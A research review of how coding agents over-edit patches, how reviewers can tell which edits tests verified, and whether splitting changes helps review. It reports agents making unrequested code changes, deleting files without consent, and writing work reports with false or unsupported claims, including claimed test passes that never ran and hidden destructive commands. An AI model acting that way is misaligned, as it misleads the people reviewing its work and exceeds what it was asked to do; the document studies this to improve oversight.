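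A bug may have more than one good fix, so a large repair may contain no unnecessary edits. To test this, one annotator inspected 100 passing repairs with a high excess, without seeing which model had written them. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and could not decide about four. Excluding those four, 82.3% of the repairs contained unnecessary edits, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.5% to 88.6%. The sample included only repairs with a high excess, so this figure doesn't measure how often ordinary repairs contain unnecessary edits.

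### Counting the lines a repair needed

The differences between models persist in longer programs, and even when the models are told to make minimal edits. Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, had language models plant one to four single-line bugs in each program, then told nine models to repair the programs with as few edits as possible. Besides running tests, they scored the 5,751 resulting tasks on recall, the share of planted bugs that the model fixed, and precision, the share of the model's changed lines that the repairs needed. If a model fixes two one-line bugs by changing ten lines, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. The benchmark is slightly more lenient, because it allows up to two extra lines per bug if the model's repair depends on them.

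Chai and colleagues scored each bug separately. They combined the model's edits for that bug with the correct repairs for all the others and ran the tests, so a model got credit for fixing one bug even if it had missed another.

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed the tests on 76% of tasks, so their pass rates don't show that GPT-5.1-Codex's patches contained far more unnecessary changes. Its precision was 40%, compared with 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed the tests on 79% of tasks with a precision of 45%.

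Chai and colleagues removed 1,838 tasks that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly, so precision on an unfiltered set would be higher. Precision also falls when a repair fails, so a model that changes one line and gets it wrong scores zero even though it has not over-edited. Low precision is a sign of over-editing mainly when the model fixes most of the bugs, as GPT-5.1-Codex did.

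A second set of 484 tasks has bugs that span several lines, and nearly half of these tasks use files of 110 to 1,222 lines from real projects. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a precision of 78%, while GPT-5.5 had 61% despite passing 84% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 therefore trails the same two models in much longer code, which partly answers the objection that Zhu and colleagues' functions were too short. The evidence on long files is limited because they all come from six projects.

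Chai and colleagues gave models up to three attempts at each of 500 tasks, with the tests and error messages available. The models passed more tests, but their precision stayed the same or fell in most cases. Claude Code, the most precise agent, reached only about 50% precision. The researchers argue that the models responded to failed tests by rewriting more code instead of using the failures to locate the fault.

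Some of the extra edits introduced new bugs. Among the inspected failed patches that contained some correct edits, 39% fixed every planted bug but failed because the model had introduced a new one.

### When no change is needed

An extreme version of the test gives an agent a bug report for a bug that no longer exists, as happens in practice when, for example, someone else has already fixed it. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such cases, FixedBench, in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each project and gave the agent the original report. The agent could add tests or documentation, but any change to the program's code counted as a failure.

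Five models, each working in its own developer's agent software, made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 35% and GPT-5.4 mini in 39.5%, even though the agents could run the program and the latest commit in the Git history contained the fix. With neither the history nor a working setup, the rates rose to 50% and 47.5%. Adding a correct test for the bug to the project lowered the rates only to 27% and 30%. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error.

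Gloaguen and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. In 87% of the runs that ended in an unnecessary edit, the agent changed code unrelated to the bug report, often to fix a similar problem. In 47%, it made an edit that didn't affect the program's behavior, though this is probably an overestimate because human labellers used that category less often. In 26%, it recognized that the bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway.

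Gloaguen and colleagues explain the results as an "action bias", which they attribute to training on tasks that nearly always require a change. Their follow-up test complicates that explanation. They took 150 tasks in which a weaker model's patch had failed to fix the bug, left the bad patch in place and again gave the agents the report. These tasks did need a change, but Sonnet 4.6 changed the code in only 29% of them and GPT-5.4 mini in 23%.

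Both agents therefore edited broken code less often than code that was already correct, and for GPT-5.4 mini the gap was large. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, because the second contains only bugs that the weaker model could not fix. Still, agents with a bias toward action should have edited the broken code at least as often. It seems more likely that they could not reliably tell whether a fix was complete, and that an existing patch for the same problem led them to stop. Reviewers should therefore treat an agent's decision to edit code as only weak evidence that the code needed editing.

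### Editing another model's code

Agents usually work on code that somebody else wrote, which may encourage extra edits. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write their own versions of functions from projects in the programming language Rust, then kept the versions that passed the tests and did not closely resemble the original. Each model then made the same requested change to every version, including its own.

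Zhong and colleagues had no known smallest edit to compare against in this experiment, so they scored the five models' edits relative to each other. On every task, the smallest edit scored 0 and the largest scored 1. Qwen3.5 35B averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on the other models' code. Across the four open-weight models, edits to a model's own code were smaller in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of those differences were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance.

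The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not follow the pattern. It averaged 0.32 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.33 on the other models' code. The study included no larger commercial models, so we don't know whether the models most programmers use show the effect. The comparisons also cover different functions, because the models did not all succeed in writing the same ones. Olmo3 7B contributed 79 tasks and Qwen3.5 603. The scores include edits that failed the tests, so a larger edit might sometimes reflect a failed attempt to understand unfamiliar code.

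Some of the extra edits are a matter of taste. In one case, Olmo3 7B renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` while making an unrelated change to a function that Qwen3.5 had written.

### Models released since mid-2026

The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer current, and the evidence on their successors is indirect. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints. That should help when a user sets a limit, such as "change only this function", but over-editing mostly happens when the user hasn't set one.

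*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested for unrequested actions, such as deleting files. Claude Code took none when the prompt stated what the user had consented to, but the rate rose to 17.1% when the prompt left that out.

A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's patch. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists "scope discipline" among the grading criteria, alongside correctness, test quality and style. But each patch gets a single weighted score, or zero if it fails any criterion marked essential, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A model's score could therefore rise because it writes better code, even if it adds just as much unrequested code.

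### Are unneeded edits also guesses?

An edit is unneeded if the task's tests pass without it. In the planted-bug experiments, unneeded edits are often speculative too, because the smallest repair passes every test by itself. No test fails when the model's extra code is missing, so no fail-to-pass test can verify that code.

Existing tests or the compiler can catch mistakes in some of the additions. When DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote the fruit count, a test that compared the totals with expected answers would have caught most mistakes. When Olmo3 7B renamed a variable, the code would not have compiled if the model had missed one of the places where the variable was used. Both edits waste a reviewer's time but carry little risk.

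Defensive checks are more often guesses. They usually affect only unusual inputs, which the tests may not include, so a check that handles a missing value incorrectly can still pass every test. Changed outputs are even riskier. GPT-5.5's single array of processor readings passed the tests, but a program that expects one record per line would fail to read it. Such cases are probably common in agents' patches too, since most of the unneeded pieces that Goel and colleagues probed changed the program's behavior.

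In 41% of the FixedBench runs where Sonnet 4.6 made an unnecessary edit, it also added a test for the reported bug. The bug was already fixed, so a correct test would pass with or without the edit. A reviewer could mistake the passing test for evidence supporting the edit.

Some edits that a task does not need still fix real bugs. Chai and colleagues inspected patches that fixed every planted bug but also made other changes. In 1.9% of these patches, precision was low because the model had fixed a real bug in the reference solution. Removing every change the tests did not require would have restored those bugs.

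An edit that the task needs can still be a guess. The models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had no tests to run, so even a perfect one-token repair was unverified until the researchers checked it. Tests can also miss errors. Chai and colleagues estimate that 1.85% of the patches that pass their benchmark's tests are wrong.

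## How can anyone tell which edits in a patch were verified?

A passing test suite is evidence about a patch as a whole, because every test runs with all the edits in place. To find out which edits the tests support, someone has to undo or break each one and see whether a test fails. Without that step, a reviewer depends on the agent's account, which describes what changed better than it describes what the agent checked. In one sample of agents' reports on their work, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

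### Removing one edit at a time

The shop commit corrected a loop and added a test (edit A), guarded against a missing customer (B) and lengthened a timeout (C). To check the edits separately, a reviewer can start from the patched version, undo one edit, run the tests, and restore that edit before undoing the next.

1. Undo edit A's change to the loop but keep its test. The new test fails, with 40 orders instead of 45.
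2. Undo edit B. All the tests pass.
3. Undo edit C. All the tests pass again.

The tests would have passed without edits B and C, so they are no evidence that either edit does what the agent hoped. They show only that neither edit broke anything the tests check. Anyone who undoes edits to check them this way has to keep the new test in place, because if edit A were undone together with its test, the remaining tests would pass and A would look as unsupported as B and C.

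Goel and colleagues automated this procedure and applied it to 7,660 agent patches that had passed their tasks' tests. They split each patch into units, which are blocks of changed lines, and calculated:

necessity precision = units whose removal makes a test fail ÷ all units

For program code, the average was 0.887 on SWE-bench Verified, so about 11% of the code units in an average patch could be removed without any test failing. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages, the average was 0.797.

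Human developers' patches for the same benchmarks averaged 0.864 and 0.785. Across all the developers' SWE-bench patches combined, 33% of the code units were not needed to pass the tests, even though the projects had accepted these patches. Maintainers may therefore have wanted a unit that no test needs.

How agents compare with developers also depends on the check. Goel and colleagues tried a second standard that also counted a unit as needed if it changed the program's behavior in the same way as the developer's patch. Under that standard, agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead of developers to 4.5 points behind. This favors developers because it uses their patches as the reference.

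### Where removal gives the wrong answer

Two edits that do the same job can both look unnecessary when each is undone separately. Suppose the agent had made edit A and also added one to the page count. Either change alone would return all 45 orders, and having both would only add a request for an empty fourth page. Every test would still pass if one change were undone, but the new test would fail if both were.

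Edits that depend on each other can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent had defined the 60-second timeout as a setting in one file and used it in another. Undoing only the definition would crash the function and fail the tests, so the definition would look verified even though no test checked whether 60 seconds was a sensible choice. Undoing both edits together would reveal the gap. Goel and colleagues undid units one at a time and counted a unit as needed if the code could not be read without it, so their figures may miss some guesses like this.

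An edit can also be necessary for a test to pass and still be wrong. If the agent had repaired the loop by always fetching three pages, the test with 45 orders would fail without the edit and pass with it, just as for edit A. But a customer with 65 orders would still be missing five.

Finally, removal says little about refactoring, because undoing a correct refactoring changes no test result.

### Delta debugging

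Delta debugging is a more systematic version of the same idea. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt published it in 2002 as a way to shrink an input that makes a program fail. Applied to a patch, it looks for a small set of edits that still passes all the tests:

1. Split the edits into two halves and apply each half alone to the old code. If one half passes the tests, discard the other and repeat the step on the half that passed.
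2. If neither half passes, split the edits into smaller groups. Try each group alone, then try the patch without each group.
3. Stop when removing any single remaining edit makes a test fail.

The result is "1-minimal", meaning that no single edit can be removed on its own, although a larger group might be. For the shop commit, the search would leave only edit A. If two edits do the same job, it would keep one, and the search order would determine which. It could also remove the timeout setting together with the line that uses it.

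The number of test runs depends on how many edits are needed for the tests to pass. For a patch with 24 hunks, the median among Jiang and colleagues' regression-causing patches, removing each hunk once takes 24 runs. If only one hunk is needed, delta debugging takes at most two runs for each halving, so it finds that hunk in about ten runs. In bad cases, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of edits. A search that starts over after each successful removal could take 24 + 23 + … + 1 = 300 runs. Trying every combination of hunks would take nearly 17 million. If the test suite takes ten minutes, ten runs take less than two hours and 300 take 50 hours.

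### Line coverage and mutation testing

Line coverage takes much less computation, because a tool can record which lines run during a single pass of the test suite. It can identify some unverified edits, but it can't confirm that an edit was verified. In the shop commit, it would show that the line returning an empty list never ran, so no test can have verified it. But the corrected loop and the longer timeout both ran, and coverage can't show that the tests check only one of them.

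Mutation testing gives stronger evidence. A tool plants small bugs, called mutants, in the patched code and reruns the tests for each one. If all the tests still pass, they missed that bug.

| Check | Edit A: loop | Edit B: guard | Edit C: timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the edit | New test fails | All tests pass | All tests pass |
| Line coverage | Changed line runs | Line that returns the empty list never runs | Changed line runs |
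| Plant a bug | Loop stops a page early: new test fails | Guard returns the wrong value: all tests pass | Timeout becomes 600 seconds: all tests pass |

Mutation testing also works for refactoring. If existing tests catch bugs planted in restructured code, they would probably have caught a mistake the agent made there. But the choice of bug matters. Reversing the condition in edit B would return an empty list to every real customer and make many tests fail. That would show that the tests can detect when the guard wrongly affects real customers, but they still wouldn't check what should happen when the customer is missing.

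Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 bugs in agents' patches for 271 tasks. The tests that the agents had added caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests caught 73.2% of the bugs in code that the task needed, but only 31.2% in code that it didn't need. These rates combine many patches, so they don't show how often a single patch contains both well-tested and poorly tested code. But they are the closest thing here to a measurement of bundling, and they suggest that a good new test often does little to verify the extra code that comes with it.

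### Wrong patches that pass every test

*SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen benchmark tests, describes two ways a wrong patch can pass. In a coverage gap, no test runs the affected code, as with edit B. In a semantic blind spot, the tests run the code but do not check the behavior that matters, as with edit C.

Estimates of how often incorrect patches pass the tests vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an early agent that used GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. It also cites a study of three later systems, which found that an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect, because of a flaw in SWE-bench's validation process.

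*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used generated tests to find inputs on which patches that had passed the benchmark's tests behaved differently from the developers' fixes. Of these differences, 27.3% arose because the generated patch changed more behavior than the developer's fix. Not every difference is an error, but the benchmark's tests had detected none of them.

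Maintainers reject far more patches than these estimates suggest. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 agent pull requests. They would not have merged about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others were only badly written, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many patches were wrong. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

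A test may fail on the old code, pass on the new code, and still accept a wrong repair. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore evaluates test suites by running them on several correct and several incorrect patches for the same issue. The shop's test with 45 orders would score poorly because it accepts the version that always fetches three pages. A second test with 65 orders would reject that version.

### How often agents' pull requests include tests

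All of these methods need tests relevant to the change, and many agent pull requests don't add any. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

Much of that rise came from Codex. The share among its pull requests went from 31% in May to 58% in July, when it submitted more than two-thirds of the total. Devin submitted all the January pull requests, and the share among its pull requests was still only 34% in July.

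For most agents, bug fixes included tests less often than new features did. The share of fixes that added or changed a test ranged from 27% for Cursor to 46% for Copilot, so most fixes came without one. Some of these may have made an already failing test pass, which would be good evidence that the fix worked, but the rest gave reviewers no test that failed before the change and passed after it.

Pull requests with tests were also larger. Codex's had a median of 133 changed lines, compared with 39 for those without tests, and Claude Code's had 1,736 compared with 183. The added test code explains only part of the difference. In Claude Code's pull requests with tests, the median ratio of changed test lines to other changed lines was 0.42. Haque and colleagues did not measure how much of the other code the tests checked, so the presence of a test file is weak evidence that any particular edit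 was verified.

### Do agents describe their changes accurately?

A reviewer who has no time to remove edits or plant bugs can read the agent's description. Descriptions seldom contradict the code outright, at least by the measure Gong, Pinna and colleagues used in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026). They scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents on whether the types of file the description mentioned had changed (40% of the score), whether its length suited the amount of changed code (30%), and whether its wording suited the type of task (30%).

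By this score, 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, had highly inconsistent descriptions. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and below 1% for Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Two of the researchers also labeled 600 pull requests by hand. The score flagged only 55% of the ones they labeled clearly misaligned, and 74% of its flags were correct, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher than 1.7%.

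Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partly or clearly misaligned descriptions into eight categories. The most common were:

- changes that the description claimed but the patch did not contain (45.4%)
- significant changes that the description left out (22.0%)
- placeholder or incomplete text (18.8%)

Projects merged 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The highly inconsistent ones that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Both differences remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, task type and size of the change.

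This doesn't show that reviewers rejected the code because they noticed misleading descriptions. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and only 3.4% of those were accepted. Haque and colleagues found that Copilot often opens a pull request before changing any files. Some of the "claimed but missing" changes may therefore be plans it never carried out, and maintainers would have little reason to merge such a pull request, however well its description was written. For Claude Code, Cursor and Devin, the difference in acceptance was not statistically significant, though few of their pull requests were flagged.

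In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) studied 675 agent pull requests and found that the quality of commit messages had only a limited effect on acceptance and review time.

Agents' descriptions also compare fairly well with people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) sampled 647 agent pull requests and 571 human ones. It scored each commit message by how similar it was in meaning to one a model wrote from the patch. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. For whole pull requests, it compared the description with the commit messages, and people did slightly better, at 0.88 against 0.86.

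Similarity in meaning is a weak test of accuracy. A pull request's description could match its commit messages perfectly while both were wrong about the code. Neither study checked whether the descriptions distinguished tested edits from guesses. The shop commit's message, "Fix missing last page of results", omits the guard and the timeout, but it would probably look consistent by both methods because it matches the main change and the patch is small.

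### Claims about checks

Agents' reports are less reliable when they describe results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). That figure covers every kind of claim about the work, including wrong quantities and mistaken technical explanations, so the share of reports with a false or unsupported claim about checks could be lower but not higher.

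The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. Only 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check. In 16.5%, the agent completed a step or check but used it as proof of something else. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it, then told the user that it should start normally, but the program hung when the user tried it.

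That is the same mistake as treating the shop's passing tests as evidence for the timeout. Readers may find it harder to notice than an invented result, because the check did run and pass. But the percentages cover only claims that users questioned, so they don't show how common each kind is in all reports.

Checks can also be out of date if the code changes after they run. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, compared final reports with the recorded work. The records contradicted six reports on newly created agents, and four of these described code as working although its final version had never run. In the shop example, this would happen if the agent ran the tests after edit A, then added B and C and reported that everything passed. Reports of failure or partial completion were more reliable, and the records contradicted none of the 21.

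Outright claims that tests passed when none ran seem less common, though the evidence is thin. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared the final messages from 18 runs of each of 14 agent setups with the command logs. Parikh counted runs in which the agent claimed passing tests without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most setups never did. The count combines all three problems, so the number of runs with invented test results may be smaller.

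Inaccurate reports may make up a growing share of user complaints about coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work, and 22.58% of them involved inaccurate reporting. From February 2025 to April 2026, the rate of these episodes fell, but the share involving inaccurate reports rose. Inaccurate reports could therefore have become less frequent while other problems declined faster.

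Agents may also leave out what they did and did not verify. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a way to hand a task to a person when a fault in their environment blocked them. Almost all the handoff notes named the fault, but a language model judged that 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and verification.

Comparing a report with the command log can catch many false claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim against the preceding record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%. The detector would be less useful for the shop commit, because "all tests pass" is true and would match the log.

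## Do reviewers do better when mixed changes are split?

Splitting a mixed change seems to help reviewers understand it and may reduce false alarms, but no experiment here shows that it helps them find more defects. The direct evidence is two small experiments that predate today's coding agents. Reviewers find a larger share of the defects in small changes, but splitting a change doesn't reduce the total lines they have to read.

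### The same change as one pull request or two

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test. In it, 28 people were asked to review changes to JPacman, a Java arcade game with about 3,000 lines of code. Twelve were professional developers and the rest were master's or doctoral students. All the participants first got to know the program by adding three features to it.

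The code under review was about 100 lines in seven files. It added the logic that controls one of the game's enemies, and it refactored a method that all the enemies used by moving it into their shared parent class. The researchers planted three defects in the code. They randomly gave half of the participants everything in one pull request with a single commit, and the other half two pull requests, one for the new logic and one for the refactoring. Both groups had a similar mix of experience.

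| Outcome | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s | 0.66 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only the difference in false alarms is statistically significant. A false alarm is a review comment that reports a problem in correct code. For example, one reviewer reported an unused variable, although the variable determined how many times a loop ran and a code comment explained this.

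### How much 28 reviewers can show

The experiment was too small to establish that splitting has no effect on finding defects. Reviewers found an average of 1.4 defects in the single pull request and 1.2 in the split version. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the true effect of splitting could be anywhere from 0.8 fewer defects per reviewer to 0.4 more. A gain of 0.4 would be worthwhile, since it would mean finding about a quarter more defects. An experiment would need about 70 reviewers in each group, instead of 14, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that size. The test was also limited because only one participant found the third defect.

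The result on false alarms is fragile too. The published figures imply that six of the 14 reviewers given one pull request raised a single false alarm each, compared with one of the 14 given two pull requests. Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, gives a p-value of about 0.08 instead of 0.03.

Di Biase and colleagues also made several comparisons without correcting for how many they made. Besides the four outcomes in the table, they compared how long reviewers took to find their first and second defects. If splitting affected none of these six outcomes, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about one in four. The researchers argued that they had run too few tests to need a correction. A standard correction for the three kinds of comment alone would lower the threshold to 0.017, and the result for false alarms would no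 longer be significant.

The false-alarm counts are also open to doubt because one researcher decided whether each comment that did not identify a planted defect was a false alarm or a suggested improvement. Eight of the suggestions from the split group concerned functional checks, and two from the other group did. Such a suggestion can resemble a mistaken bug report, so a different judge might have counted more false alarms in the split group.

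Screen recordings offer a possible explanation for the difference. Reviewers with split changes more often opened related files to see how the rest of the program used the code. In the group with mixed changes, three of the six false alarms came from reviewers who worked out what the change was for and then judged it without checking how the rest of the program used it. But that approach also led to eight of the group's 20 correctly identified defects, more than any other approach, and the other three false alarms came from reviewers who had checked.

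Di Biase and colleagues recommend that authors split their changes before review, even though their experiment did not show that splitting helps reviewers find more defects. They argue that splitting did no harm, reduced false alarms and encouraged reviewers to explore the code and suggest improvements. The claim that it did no harm is too strong, because the experiment could not rule out either a substantial loss or a gain in defects found. They also expected splitting to take authors little time or effort, but did not measure this.

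The extra suggestions would be valuable if the difference were real. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier findings that most defects reviewers find affect how easily people can understand and change the code rather than whether it works. But the number of suggestions varied widely within the split group. A few talkative reviewers could account for much of the difference between 7 and 19, which is why such a large gap has a p-value of 0.4.

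### Answering questions about a change

Four years earlier, *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* (Tao and Kim, 2015) had found a clearer benefit. In the study, 18 computer science students reviewed 12 mixed changes from open-source Java projects and answered written questions about each one. Each student saw six changes in one session as the usual list of changed files, and the other six in another session as a list of "slices", each containing related edits. Half of the students saw the slices first.

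The average score was 7.94 with files and 9.40 with slices, an improvement of 18%. The p-value was 0.01 in a test for improvement only, and would be about 0.02 in a test for a difference in either direction. The students took an average of 41 minutes with slices and 36 minutes with files, a difference Tao and Kim attribute mainly to the unfamiliar format.

Many of the questions were about what a change did. For some, the students had to list the issues it addressed or say whether any part of it didn't match the rest. A display that separates the edits into three groups contains part of the answer. The result suggests that the students understood what was in a change, which is still useful because a reviewer who doesn't realize that a bug fix also changes a timeout can't evaluate the timeout. It doesn't show that they could tell whether the code was correct.

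Only one question directly asked students to find a problem in the code. A developer of the build tool Ant had renamed a method's input from `force` to `forceOverwrite` but left the old name in the line that was supposed to use it, so the input had no effect. No test caught the mistake, and the same developer corrected it soon afterwards. The slices separated this edit from the rest of the change, which should have made the bug easier to see. But Tao and Kim report only total scores, so we can't tell whether more students found it with the slices.

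The experiment also tested splitting under favorable conditions. Tao and Kim had written a program that split 54 of 78 mixed changes exactly as three human judges did, and they chose all 12 changes for the experiment from those 54. They left it to a later study to test whether bad splits might confuse reviewers.

### Developers' opinions of split changes

Barnett, Bird and colleagues at Microsoft built ClusterChanges, a tool that groups edits that define and use the same parts of a program. *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (2015) describes running it on 1,000 changes that Microsoft Office 2013 developers had submitted for review. Nearly 42% contained at least two separate groups of related edits, not counting groups confined to a single method.

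The researchers then showed 20 developers how the tool had split their own changes. Sixteen agreed that the groups were independent, that the edits within each belonged together, and that no group was missing. Some asked to use the tool for their own reviews. This is good evidence that the splits made sense to the people who wrote the code, but they already understood the changes, and the study did not measure whether splitting helped anyone review them better.

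A later study has a similar limitation. *Decomposing composite changes for code review and regression test* (2019) reports that professional engineers at PayPal found a splitting tool helpful for understanding and validating mixed changes. Developers' opinions affect whether a team adopts a tool, but they can be more favorable than the measured results. In the JPacman experiment, reviewers of the split version rated it as better structured but answered questions about its purpose no more accurately than the other group.

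### Why the two experiments disagree

Di Biase and colleagues tried to replicate Tao and Kim's results. Like Tao and Kim, they found no time saving from splitting changes, but they did not find better understanding. The most likely reason is that their questions were too easy. Participants rated four statements about the purpose of the change, such as whether it included refactoring some methods, and both groups generally got them right. Tao and Kim's students had to explain changes in their own words, which left more room for a difference between the formats.

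The designs also differed in sensitivity. Tao and Kim had each student work with both formats, so they could compare a student's two scores and largely cancel out differences in ability. Di Biase and colleagues' reviewers, who ranged from master's students to experienced developers, each saw only one format, and such differences in experience can easily hide a modest effect in groups of 14. The advantage of their design is that nobody could learn from the first format and do better with the second.

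The two studies also split changes differently. Tao and Kim's students could move between the slices of a change on one page. Di Biase and colleagues' reviewers had to finish one pull request, open another and reorient themselves. Reviewers who found two defects took an average of 388 seconds to find the second one when the change was split and 263 seconds when it was not. There were only six such reviewers in each group and the difference was not significant, but it fits the researchers' suggestion that switching between pull requests adds overhead.

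The experiments mostly measured different things, so these differences don't make one right and the other wrong. A reviewer can know exactly what a change is for and still miss a defect in it.

Later papers sometimes overstate what this research found. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, write that tangled pull requests significantly impede the detection of defects. They cite Tao and Kim, who did not report how many defects anyone found, and a study of models that predict defects. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can organize a patch into commits, cites di Biase and colleagues as evidence that splitting changes reduces context-seeking, but di Biase and colleagues observed more context-seeking when changes were split.

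### Reviewers miss more in large changes

The case for splitting often relies on a different finding, that people review small changes more thoroughly. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, had 50 people, nearly all of them professionals, review one small and two large changes to a text editor. The small change displayed 31 lines of code and contained three defects. One large change displayed 233 lines and contained ten defects, and the other displayed 490 lines and contained nine.

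Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones. Some defects are harder to spot than others, so the researchers also compared a single type, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found the error. The 490-line change had two such errors, and of the 25 people who reviewed it before the other large change, nine (36%) found the first and eight (32%) found the second.

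The small change always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the gap. It probably wasn't the main cause, because the 25 people who reviewed the 490-line change last found these errors about as often, with ten finding the first and eight the second. People did lose patience with the large changes. Only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the small review finished all three, and the results cover only those 50.

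*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a study by dos Santos and Nunes (2017) in which larger patches did worse on every measure of effective review. However, Baum and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects in which reviewers found more defects in larger changes. They suggest that large changes contain more defects to begin with, so reviewers can find more of them while missing a greater share.

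### Size and splitting are different questions

Baum and colleagues' two large changes each had one purpose, as one was a refactoring and the other improved the editor's search. The experiment therefore shows that large changes are hard to review even when they are not tangled. It does not show what would happen if one reviewer received the 490-line change split into 16 small ones.

The answer may depend on how much time the reviewer spends. Kamalı and colleagues cite advice not to review code faster than 200 lines an hour. Based on the published averages, Baum and colleagues' reviewers covered the small change at about 220 lines an hour and the large ones at about 520 and 1,230. At 200 lines an hour, the 490-line change would have taken more than two hours, but reviewers spent an average of 24 minutes on it. The time spent on the small change includes some time getting used to the website,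 but that can't explain a difference this large.

Reviewers who took longer tended to find more defects, and review time predicted the number found better than professional experience or working memory did. Small changes may therefore get better reviews largely because people give each line more attention. If so, splitting would help only when it leads reviewers to spend more time in total. It did not in the JPacman experiment, where reviewers took about 14 minutes for one pull request and 13 for two, and found a similar number of defects. That change was only about 100 lines long, so its reviewers may not have been overloaded. Di Biase and colleagues acknowledge that splitting might make more difference for larger changes, or for maintainers who review many changes a day.

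Newer data from real projects supports part of this account. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analyzed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, each changing at least two files. Each additional file lowered the odds that a reviewer would comment on any given file by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds of a given file receiving a comment are about half as high in a ten-file pull request as in a two-file one.

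But Rahman and colleagues found a higher rate of hidden bugs in very small pull requests than in some larger ones. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug-fixing commit to that file. By this measure, the rate was over 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and over 59% for those with 20 or more. The researchers suggest that very small pull requests may not give reviewers enough context.

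This is weak evidence against splitting. The later fix may have been unrelated to the earlier change, and small pull requests may often involve files that developers are constantly repairing. The overall association with size was also weak, and the analysis left out pull requests that changed a single file, as many split changes would. Still, the context explanation is plausible. If an author puts a new setting in one pull request and the code that uses it in another, a reviewer who sees only the first can't judge whether the setting makes sense.

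### AI reviewers

Language models now review many pull requests, but there seems to be no published experiment that plants defects in a change and compares how many an AI reviewer finds in the split and unsplit versions. Recent work such as *AtomicCommitBench* tests whether agents can produce well-organized commits, not how well they review them.

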